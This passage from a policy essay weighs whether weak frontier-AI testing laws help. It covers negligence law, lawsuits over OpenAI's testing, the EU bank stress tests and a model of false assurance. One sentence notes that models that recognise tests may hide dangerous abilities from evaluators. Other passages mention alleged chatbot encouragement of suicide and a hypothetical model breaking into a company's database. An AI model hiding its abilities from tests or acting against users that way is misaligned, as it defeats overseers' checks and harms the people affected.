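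Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983), a meta-analysis, found a real but small average effect, and nearly half of the studies it covered found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Other reviews from the 1980s put the average correlation between the first request and later agreement at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 is about the difference between 45 and 55 per cent of people agreeing. A difference that size could still decide a close vote if the effect carried over to legislatures.

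The foot-in-the-door effect may well not carry over to AI legislation. The participants in the experiments were individuals who usually faced a second request within days or weeks, with nobody arguing against it. Years may pass between two AI laws. By then many legislators have left office, and companies pay lobbyists to oppose the next bill.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether offering a weak policy can reduce support for a stronger one in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). They asked people which climate policies they would introduce. Some could choose only a carbon tax, while others could choose the tax, a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, or both. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers suggest that it gave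 people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

When participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, the tax no longer lost support, and the nudge did not become less popular. This suggests that defenders of a weak AI law should say openly that it is weak. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people considered both policies at once, so the experiments show only what may happen when a mild bill competes with a strong one. They cannot show how people would feel after living under the mild policy for five years, when new agencies and cheaper compliance might have begun to help the stronger one.

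### Supporting weak rules without a ratchet

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, support weak rules even though they doubt that these will lead to stronger ones. They think weak rules will do little to prevent a catastrophe and would much prefer strong ones. But they expect published tests and protected whistleblowers to make alarming behaviour more visible, and a future ban would require governments to know who can build such systems.

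On this view, the main drawback of a weak rule is the time campaigners spend on it. If a weak bill has no stronger rival, they give up almost nothing else by supporting it. This was roughly the case in California in 2025, a year after the governor had vetoed the stronger bill. In New York, a stronger bill had already passed the legislature, so every concession meant giving something up. Whether a stronger bill is possible also matters for the FRONTIER Act, because the next Congress may be willing to pass one.

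## Do they make negligence easier to prove?

The last of the four claims for imperfect rules is that required tests and published frameworks will supply evidence for negligence suits, an injured person's main remedy against an AI developer. These records can do much to show that a developer was careless and knew of the danger. However, none of the three state laws gives accident victims a new right to sue, and the best-known cases so far concern testing that developers did before those laws took effect.

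### What an injured person has to prove

A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Duty is often easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone, including AI developers, already has a general duty not to injure other people or damage their property through carelessness. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database. It destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law currently gives that company no remedy.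 Hugging Face may have been in a similar position after the attack of July 2026, if its main loss was the cost of the clean-up. Better test records would not help a company in that position, because the developer owes it no duty to prevent that kind of loss.

Breach is harder to prove. A jury has to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, with few earlier cases or settled practices to go by because the technology is new. The developer holds most of the facts, and many of the experts who could explain them have ties to the industry.

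The harm must also have been foreseeable. If a criminal misused the model, the developer can argue that nobody could have expected it, and a court that agrees will usually not hold the developer liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on this, as they do on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. But a developer cannot easily argue that a danger was unforeseeable if its own safety framework describes it.

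A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a test must also show that running it would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have found the flaw and held the model back. Courts sometimes accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung condition after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, and not the drug itself, had made her ill. The appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it.

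### The price of a missing precaution

American judges often explain breach by comparing costs. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been on board was ashore. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the size of the loss, and *P* the probability of the loss without the precaution. Leaving the precaution out is unreasonable if

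B < P × L

Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so *P* then stands for the reduction in probability. Suppose another round of testing would cost $5 million and cut the probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The testing saves $10 million in expectation, twice its $5 million cost, so omitting it is unreasonable. If it cut the probability by only 0.04 points, it would save $4 million, and a reasonable developer could skip it. Whether omitting the testing is unreasonable therefore depends on a tiny difference in a probability that nobody can measure directly.

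A test reduces that probability only if it finds a flaw and the developer acts on the result. The reduction could be 0.1 percentage points if the model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the test would find half of such flaws, the developer would fix every flaw found, and one unfixed flaw in five would lead to the loss (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001). A required evaluation records some of these figures, but the parties would still have to argue over the others.

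| Quantity | Value in the example | What the records can show |
|---|---:|---|
| Cost of the extra testing | $5 million | Usually nothing in public; the developer's internal budgets may show it |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 1% | Test results and the developer's own risk assessment give some indication |
| Share of flaws the test finds | 50% | Little, unless the developer tried the test on a model known to have the flaw |
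| Chance that a flaw leads to the loss | 20% | Little; experts will have to estimate it |
| Size of the loss | $10 billion | The scenarios in the risk assessment suggest a scale |

So the records will seldom give a jury all the values in the formula, but juries usually aren't asked to apply it. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A dated document in which the developer describes a danger and a way to reduce it may be more useful for that decision than an estimate of *P*.

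### How a rule becomes evidence

If a developer violates a statute meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that happened, the plaintiff can use the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The three states with frontier AI laws differ in how much weight they give a violation. California presumes that the defendant was negligent but allows a rebuttal. New York generally treats the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh along with the other evidence.

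Much depends on which duty the developer broke. If it released a model without a safeguard that its framework promised, the violation could well have caused the harm. If it reported an incident a week late, the delay cannot have caused that incident, though it might have contributed to a later one. Because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, a developer could also argue that the statute was not meant to protect someone who lost $10,000 to a fraudulent AI agent.

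Plaintiffs can also use the framework as a standard for judging the developer's conduct. Courts are normally wary of using a company's internal rules this way, because a company that sets itself high standards could end up worse off than one that sets none. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care. Plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 and RAISE now give a large developer a legal duty to follow its framework, but this helps them little if the framework commits the developer to hardly anything.

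Published frameworks also show what the rest of the industry does. Failing to follow an industry's safety practices is strong evidence of carelessness, but following them is not a complete defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Learned Hand. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. The crews would have heard the forecast and taken shelter if they had had working radio receivers, but tug owners did not generally provide radios. Hand still found against the owners, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device and "courts must in the end say what is required." *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. The paper concludes that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework,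 may already carry legal weight.

Suppose four of five leading developers report that outsiders test their models before release. If the fifth does not allow this and its model causes a disaster, it will have to explain why. But a custom among five to ten companies is weak evidence, and the companies can keep it undemanding. Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could strengthen this kind of evidence. Under this proposal, if a developer left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe, the developer would owe extra damages and its directors could be personally liable.

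Test results matter most as proof of what a developer knew. A developer whose model failed a test can hardly say that the danger was unforeseeable. If it released the model without acting on the result, the plaintiff can also ask for punitive damages, which courts award for reckless indifference to other people's safety. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability is this kind of evidence. If someone used Astra in a major cyberattack, OpenAI would probably have to concede that it foresaw such attacks and argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

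### Private suits under the three laws

| Law | Can a victim sue for a violation? | Effect on existing remedies | Other clauses that matter in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The law does not mention such suits; only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty | Preserves them | Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| New York RAISE Act | No, expressly | Preserves them | A large developer may argue that somebody else was responsible |
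| Illinois SB 315 | No, expressly | The Act's duties add to those under other law | Developers must keep unredacted audit reports |

Under SB 53, as reproduced on AGORA, the law's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's statute contains the same words but bars private suits a few sections later (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that Illinois has a similar bar and that California has no comparable clause. California's legislature probably did not intend the omission to create a right to sue, since in the same session it passed SB 243, which expressly lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

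Plaintiffs could sue for negligence before these laws, so they do not need a new right to do so. It is unclear how much a violation would help them prove their case. A New York judge could reason that the legislature refused to let victims enforce RAISE, and that treating every violation as negligence in itself would let them do nearly the same thing. The clause on existing remedies supports the opposite conclusion. A likely compromise is to let the jury hear about the violation without telling it that the violation alone proves negligence.

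California and New York also stated in their legislative findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A plaintiff can quote this, but a finding does not impose a duty. AB 316, a separate 2025 California law, may be more useful in court because it stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

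The duties to keep records could help plaintiffs in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A developer that redacts something it publishes under SB 53 must keep the unredacted original for five years. In Illinois, it must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. A plaintiff could find that an expert had already described the developer's carelessness in that report. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not bar their use as evidence in court.

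### Lawsuits over OpenAI's testing

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI cut its planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o from months to one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations.

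| Case | Use of OpenAI's testing | Latest filing that Ramakrishnan cites |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Alleges that the company cut the evaluation to one week | OpenAI's answer, November 2025 |
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Makes the same allegation | Complaint, November 2025 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Adds that Microsoft approved the release knowing that testing had been cut short | Complaint, December 2025 |
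| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Makes similar allegations in federal court | Complaint, December 2025 |

OpenAI replied in *Raine* that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model "passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". Both sides therefore rely on the same tests. Ramakrishnan found no case of this kind in which a developer argued that the model's behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. Each said it had taken reasonable precautions, so the quality of the testing is central, and a jury would need to know whether the tests resembled the long conversations at issue.

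These cases support the idea that test records matter in a negligence suit, but they are weak evidence about the frontier laws. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, long before SB 53 took effect, and published its scorecard voluntarily. The deaths in these suits are far below the scale of harm that the state frameworks must address. California's own suit against OpenAI also quotes the company's safety assurances but does not rely on SB 53.

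None of the suits against OpenAI in the table has produced a finding about what reasonable testing requires, either. An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got past a motion to dismiss in a Florida federal court in 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. Most strong claims settle, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, so the law may take years to develop.

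In the most shocking cases, plaintiffs may not need the records. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a user towards suicide, the jury should be free to infer without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference about accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. If courts adopted the proposal, required evaluations would matter mainly when the fault is less obvious, such as when a criminal gets past the developer's safeguards to carry out a cyberattack.

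### Would a developer rather not know?

If a failed test can cause a company to lose a lawsuit, its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have long faced this incentive. In a simple example with invented figures, a developer is considering a test that costs $1 million. The model has a 10 per cent chance of having a flaw, and a flaw would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a successful lawsuit. The jury would award $100 million if the developer did not know about the flaw and $300 million if it did.

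Without the test, the developer's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $500,000. If it runs the test but leaves any flaw unfixed, it should expect to pay $1.5 million in damages plus $1 million for the test, or $2.5 million in total. If fixing a flaw costs $20 million, the expected cost of testing and fixing is $3 million. A developer that cared only about money would not test, even if it were certain to be fined $1 million for skipping the test.

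Ramakrishnan considers this effect especially worrying in AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. The causation requirement can even favour the more dangerous kind of release. The victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published the model's weights than if it kept the model on its own servers and logged its use.

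This is as much an argument for required testing as against it, because a developer that has to test cannot protect itself by staying ignorant, though it can still choose easy tests. To discourage this ignorance, Ramakrishnan would add extra damages when a developer loses a suit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. In the Wall Street Journal in 2024, he wrote that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks developers should also have a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties checking their work.

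### When compliance becomes a defence

A developer that has followed the law will tell the jury so. Under the general American rule, complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out negligence. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. A developer could still lose a negligence case if it ran every test its framework calls for but skipped the $5 million round in the earlier example.

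Jurors may nonetheless give compliance more weight than it deserves. An Illinois audit report that finds "substantial compliance" looks like a finding that the model is safe, but it does not certify safety. The plaintiff's lawyer can explain the difference, but may not persuade jurors without an expert witness.

A statutory safe harbour would change the rule. In the milder form, compliance creates a presumption that the company was careful. Texas gives manufacturers this presumption when they meet a mandatory federal safety standard, but a plaintiff can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. In the stronger form, compliance defeats the claim. From the mid-1990s until its legislature repealed the law in 2023, Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs. Under a rule like Michigan's, the developer that skipped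 the $5 million round would win without a jury considering whether the round was worth its cost.

Supporters of safe harbours can reasonably argue that protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to test more and report the results more frankly. But the protection makes sense only if the required tests are demanding. SB 53 sets no minimum tests, so a safe harbour for complying with it would let each developer set the standard that protects it from lawsuits. A presumption of reasonable care that a developer loses by hiding or skipping a test would keep much of the incentive and do less damage than a safe harbour.

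The safe harbours in the state laws are much narrower. In Illinois, a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the Act, including its audit requirement, as Wilson Sonsini explains. In California and New York, the safe harbour covers only incident reports. None of these provisions protects a developer from a negligence suit.

### Losses no company can pay

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes or do nothing.

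| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

By Hand's formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, because moving up to it from the advanced programme costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion. If it were liable regardless of how careful it had been, it would choose the basic programme, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of winning in court. This works for the advanced programme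 if a jury would accept it as reasonable, since spending $50 million to escape liability is cheaper than $60 million. But the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme to avoid a total expected cost of $60 million, even if better evidence made negligence easier to prove.

Liability can even increase risk after a first disaster. A developer that expects to go bankrupt when the case ends has little more to lose, and may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

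The US nuclear industry's solution was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry has to pay after an accident and ensures that the money is available quickly. Kierans and colleagues see the cap as a possible reward for AI developers that accept certification, but point out that it does not reduce the harm an accident could do. To get the developer in the example to spend the full $200 million, a legislature would have to require the comprehensive programme before anything went wrong, and none of the three state laws does this.

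## When does false assurance make a rule worse than none?

Rules built on weak tests can train officials, reveal information and help victims in court, yet still do more harm than good. This would happen if people dropped their own precautions after seeing that a model had passed, and this let through more dangerous models than the rule had stopped. Defenders accept that people will drop some precautions, but bet that the benefits will outweigh the harm. Under simple assumptions, the bet is safe if the required tests catch at least as many dangerous models as everyone else's precautions do, but it becomes risky when the tests are weak and those precautions are strong.

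### From a pass to a dropped precaution

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to manage its patient records. Its security team would normally spend a month trying to break the agent. The vendor produces a report that the underlying model passed the safety tests in the developer's framework, and the hospital cuts its testing to a week. Nobody has lied, and the developer may have tested the model well, but the tests covered help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. If the agent has a flaw that the full month would have exposed, the hospital would have been safer without the report.

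Testing organisations can make the same mistake. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), describes how the institute saves time by testing models in three tiers. The first is a set of automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend one or two weeks trying to bring out more of the model's abilities. Another worrying result can lead to several weeks of work by outside experts and volunteers. The institute says the automated tests have low accuracy, so a dangerous model that passes them may never be examined thoroughly. It treats this as an open scientific problem.

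The fiercest critics of safety testing, who want governments to ban superintelligent AI, argue that a test reduces risk only if somebody must act on a bad result, and that no law yet forces a company to withhold a model because an outside evaluator found it dangerous. Without such a law, they argue, a failed test changes little, but a company still gets good publicity from a pass. They also think that when respected evaluators publish technical findings without mentioning extinction, the public concludes that nothing is urgent.

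The critics' claim that testing depends on the developer's willingness to act was more accurate in 2024 than in late 2026. OpenAI tightened its internal security because GPT-6 Astra did too well on cyber tests, and the European Commission can now restrict a model that poses a systemic risk. But OpenAI was following its own framework, and the Commission has not yet used that power, so the critics are still right about most testing.

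Evaluators have tried to stop people from reading too much into a pass. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It called its work a secondary check and left release decisions to developers. After a year in which it evaluated 16 models, it repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates". At least one industry body, the British trade association techUK (2024), passed this on correctly, telling its members that the tests were early warnings and not stamps of approval. But disclaimers only work on people who see them, and the hospital in the example saw the vendor's report instead.

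### Who has to prove what?

Leading AI researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Some critics of testing conclude that developers should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before continuing it. A testing regime instead lets developers proceed unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

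The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose that no feasible test can show whether a model would cause a disaster once in 100,000 uses. Inconclusive tests would then keep the model in the laboratory if the developer has to prove safety, but allow its release if the public has to prove danger.

In a country with no AI law, the burden of stopping a release already falls on the public, because a company may release what it likes and anyone who objects has to persuade a legislature first. Making the company test its model and publish the results moves a little of that burden onto the company. The critics are comparing testing rules with a ban or a licensing system. Most existing rules do look weak by comparison, but that doesn't show they are worse than no rules.

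Another reply is that a legislature wanting developers to prove their models safe will need people who can judge the proofs, and requiring companies to work with existing evaluators is easier than creating an inspectorate from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration, which judged proofs of drug safety after 1938, had developed under a much weaker law.

The burden of proof could still shift informally. Before anyone has tested a model, uncertainty about its risks is a reason for caution. After a clean test, a legislator may start asking sceptics to say exactly what is wrong with it. Even an accurate result can have this effect. If an evaluator correctly reports that this year's model can't help build a weapon, officials may prepare less for next year's, although the result is little evidence about that model. This is the most persuasive form of the burden-of-proof argument, and it depends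 on how people react to a pass. Those reactions are hard to observe in AI because the tests are so new, but banking has a longer record.

### European banks that passed

In July 2010, during a crisis over Greek government debt, European supervisors tested whether the continent's banks could survive another recession. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) covered 91 banks that held 65 per cent of the EU banking sector's assets. The test used each bank's Tier 1 ratio, which is its loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €7 billion of this capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 7 per cent, and a loss of €2 billion cuts it to 5 per cent. A bank passed if its projected ratio at the end of 2011 was at least 6 per cent, compared with a legal minimum of 4 per cent.

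In the harsher of two economic scenarios, the EU economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4 per cent in 2011, which was about three percentage points less growth over the two years than in the milder scenario. The supervisors also marked down government bonds, by 23.1 per cent for Greece, 14.1 per cent for Portugal, 12.8 per cent for Ireland and 4.7 per cent for Germany. These markdowns applied only to bonds that banks held for trading. A bank with €1 billion of Irish bonds lost €128 million if it held them for trading, but did not have to take that loss if it meant to keep them until repayment.

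The supervisors left out two important dangers. They assumed that no government would default, and they didn't directly test whether a bank could keep borrowing the cash it needed. The European Central Bank's vice-president said that considering a default would have been "self-contradictory", according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Large banks used their internal models to estimate losses under the scenarios, and national supervisors then challenged the results.

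Seven banks failed the stress tests, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests* counted another 20 with ratios between 6 and 7 per cent. CEBS concluded that the banking system seemed rather resilient, but noted that this was partly due to government support and warned against complacency.

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) was one of the banks that passed. AIB reported that its ratio was 7.0 per cent at the end of 2009 and would rise to 7.2 per cent in the recession, then fall to 6.5 per cent after the shock to government bonds. A bank's ratio does not normally rise in a recession, but AIB's result relied on €7.4 billion of capital that it had promised to raise and did not yet have (The Irish Times, *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*). The broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that the government might have to step in if the plan failed. AIB's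 press release, *CEBS Stress Test* (2010), opened with the statement that the bank had exceeded the threshold in every scenario.

Bank of Ireland passed too, with 7.1 per cent. Four months later, both banks were waiting for bailouts, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). On November 28, Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue package from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, with up to €35 billion for its banks. The following March, a much stricter Irish test showed that four of the country's banks needed another €24 billion.

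The European Banking Authority replaced CEBS in January 2011 and ran its own stress test that summer. According to its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), the test used a stricter definition of capital, and banks now also had to set money aside against government bonds they meant to keep.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark | Tier 1 ratio of 6% | Core Tier 1 ratio of 5% |
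| Shock to the economy | About 3 points less growth than in the milder scenario | GDP 4 points below the forecast |
| Default by a government | Excluded | Excluded |
| Banks that failed | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Passed, then needed rescue | AIB and Bank of Ireland, November 2010 | Dexia, October 2011 |

Twenty banks would have failed the 2011 test, by a total of €26.8 billion, if it had used only their accounts from the end of 2010. But the authority let banks count new capital raised by the end of April, which came to about €50 billion. Without the new capital, the three Irish banks in the test, two of which had passed a year earlier, would have finished with an average ratio of −0.1 per cent.

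Both Belgian banks scored above 10 per cent, twice the pass mark. One of them, Dexia, lent to local governments and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. As the debt crisis deepened, other institutions became unwilling to lend to it. In October 2011, less than three months after the results, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break the bank up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia lost €11.6 billion that year. A test of capital could easily miss this danger, because a bank with plenty of capital on paper can still run out of cash.

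Supervisors then changed their methods. In late 2011, the European Banking Authority told large banks to value government bonds at market prices and reach a capital ratio of 9 per cent, which left them about €115 billion short. Much of the increase from July's €2.5 billion came from the higher standard. In 2014, the European Central Bank checked banks' loan valuations before testing the banks, and 25 of 130 fell short. By 2016, the European Banking Authority had stopped using the words "pass" and "fail", according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland among worst performers in stress tests*. Readers could still compare AIB's ratio, which fell to 4.3 per cent in that year's harsh scenario, with the 5.5 per cent that markets and regulators usually expected.

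### Did the first bank tests do harm?

The early tests clearly missed serious problems. They made matters worse only if they also led someone to take less care, and there is little evidence that they did.

Ireland's central bank had already completed a national test in March 2010. According to ForexLive's *Says Ireland Budget Deficit Efforts "Broadly On Track"*, the bank's governor, Patrick Honohan, said that the national test had assumed heavier loan losses than the European one. AIB still had to raise the €7.4 billion required under the national test, even though it had passed the European one.

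The two tests seemed to confirm each other. When the European results came out, Ireland's financial regulator called them consistent with the earlier exercise, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. An observer who treated the tests as independent checks would have become more confident after the second, although both had been too optimistic about the same banks.

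Investors were harder to reassure. BIS recorded complaints that the 2010 test was not demanding enough, and the next summer The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved* called the new results largely a non-event for the Irish banks. A test that people distrust can't give them much false assurance, but the distrust was also harmful, because sound banks could no longer reassure anyone by passing.

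The tests also did some good. Supervisors published each bank's holdings of government debt, which the ECB (2010) welcomed in a joint statement with CEBS and the European Commission. An investor who thought Greece might default could assume a 50 per cent loss on a bank's Greek bonds and calculate how much the bank would lose. The European Banking Authority also says that banks raised the €50 billion in early 2011 partly to prepare for its test, although some would have needed the money anyway.

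The 2010 test was therefore probably more ineffective than harmful in Ireland. Dexia is a better example of possible harm. Its result was twice the pass mark, which gave three governments little reason to intervene in July 2011, but nobody can show that they would have acted sooner without that result.

The supervisors had good data, legal powers and decades of experience, but they still went wrong, partly because they excluded events that they found politically awkward or had not set out to measure. An AI developer that chooses its own tests can make the same error with less resistance.

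### How much lost vigilance cancels out a rule?

A small model makes the trade-off precise. It considers only dangerous releases, meaning models that would cause serious harm if nothing stopped them. Let

- *d* be the share of these releases that the rule stops,
- *v* be the share that other safeguards would stop if there were no rule, and
- *r* be the fraction of that protection which disappears because people trust the rule.

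Other safeguards include a developer's own caution, customers' checks, outside researchers and the fear of lawsuits. Without the rule, a share 1 − v of dangerous releases gets through. With the rule, the other safeguards stop only v(1 − r), so if the rule and the safeguards work independently, the share that gets through is

(1 − d) × (1 − v(1 − r))

The rule reduces harm when this is smaller than 1 − v. Rearranging gives

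r < d(1 − v) / (v(1 − d))

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous releases, a rule stops 20 per cent of them, and other safeguards normally stop half of any that reach them. Without the rule, 500 get through. The limit for *r* is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.25. If people drop a quarter of their safeguards, the rule stops 200 releases and the weakened safeguards stop 37.5 per cent of the other 800, so 500 still get through. If people drop only a tenth, 440 get through. If they drop half, 600 get through, 100 more than without the rule.

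The table gives the limit for other combinations. Where it says "none", the rule still reduces harm if people abandon every other safeguard.

| Share the rule stops | Others would stop 10% | Others would stop 50% | Others would stop 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 47% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | None | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | None | 100% | 25% |

In this model, false assurance can outweigh the rule's benefit only if other safeguards stop more dangerous releases than the rule does. If they stop only 10 per cent, abandoning them entirely lets through at most another 100 releases in 1,000, which is less than the benefit of a rule that stops 20 per cent. If they stop 80 per cent, however, a small lapse lets through many releases they would have caught, and a weak rule cannot make up for that. If the rule and the other safeguards each stop half, the loss cancels the rule's benefit only when people give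 up every other safeguard.

The strongest critics of testing often say that almost nothing restrains AI developers now, which means that *v* is low. If so, a required test can't reduce vigilance much, and even a poor one should help. To argue that false assurance does great damage, these critics have to believe either that today's safeguards work fairly well or that it damages something else, such as public support for stronger laws.

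Defenders also face a difficulty, because rules like SB 53 require disclosure but do not block a release, so their direct effect may be tiny. Suppose such a rule leads developers to hold back or repair 1 per cent of dangerous models, and other safeguards would stop half. The benefit is cancelled if people become less vigilant and those safeguards become just over 1 per cent less effective. The defence then depends on the claims that a rule gives people little reason to relax if it hands out no official pass, and that its main benefits come later.

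### What the model leaves out

The independence assumption probably makes the rule look more effective than it is. If required tests and other safeguards check for the same things, the tests mostly catch models that would have been stopped anyway. Suppose the rule still stops 20 per cent of dangerous releases overall, but 35 per cent of those that other safeguards would catch and only 5 per cent of those they would miss. In 1,000 releases, the rule then adds 25 new catches instead of 100, and the limit for *r* falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. Models that recognise tests make this overlap more likely, since one that hides a dangerous ability from the required test may also hide it from a customer's test. If the rule instead concentrates on what other safeguards miss, stopping 35 per cent of those releases and 5 per cent of the ones they would catch, the limit rises to about 37 per cent.

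The model also holds the number of dangerous releases fixed, although a developer that feels safer may take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Suppose developers would attempt 1,000 dangerous releases without a rule. If the rule stops 20 per cent of attempts but leads developers to make 25 per cent more of them, 1,000 of the 1,250 attempts get past the rule, as many as there would have been without it. This can happen however weak the other safeguards are, so it also applies to the cells marked "none" in the table.

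The economist Philip Trammell works out how far this could go in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). A developer chooses how capable a system to deploy. More capability, *C*, is worth more if all goes well but makes a catastrophe likelier, and safety work, *S*, reduces that danger. In his basic version the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

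where *k* is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, as long as *S* is larger than *k*. With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer sets C at 1 and survives with a probability of 61 per cent. If outsiders double the safety work to 4, the developer raises C to 3 and the probability falls to 47 per cent, so the extra safety work has made a catastrophe more likely.

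This result depends on the strong assumption that more capability always brings proportionately large gains. Airlines would gain little by flying recklessly, so safer aircraft have made flying much safer. Racing drivers gain a lot from a little more speed, and studies of American stock-car racing have found that they respond to safer cars by driving much more dangerously. Trammell expects people in most fields to offset only part of a safety improvement this way. A reader of his essay replied that AI developers currently show little restraint and so have little to give up. Trammell mostly agreed, but expected this to change once systems promise enormous benefits and pose obvious dangers.

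The essay concerns work that makes a system safer, which an evaluation alone does not do. Trammell recommends evaluations to warn developers who underestimate the danger. A test that finds a problem should therefore make developers more careful, but one that finds nothing may make them less careful, especially if they overestimate what it can detect.

The four longer-term benefits strengthen the case for the rule. If officials learn from the early tests and raise the share of dangerous releases that the rule stops from 20 to 30 per cent, the limit for *r* in the main example rises from 25 to 43 per cent. Published information and the threat of negligence suits can also strengthen other safeguards, which would make *r* negative. If those safeguards became a tenth more effective, 360 of the 1,000 dangerous releases would get through, compared with 500 without any rule. If a weak rule delayed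 a stronger one, however, that would weaken the case for it.

A rule can reduce harm and still not be worth its compliance costs. Suppose *r* is 0.2, just under the limit of 0.25, so the rule prevents 20 harmful releases in every 1,000 dangerous ones. That could justify the costs if each release would have caused a disaster, but not if each would have done a few million dollars of damage and the testing cost more than the total damage prevented.

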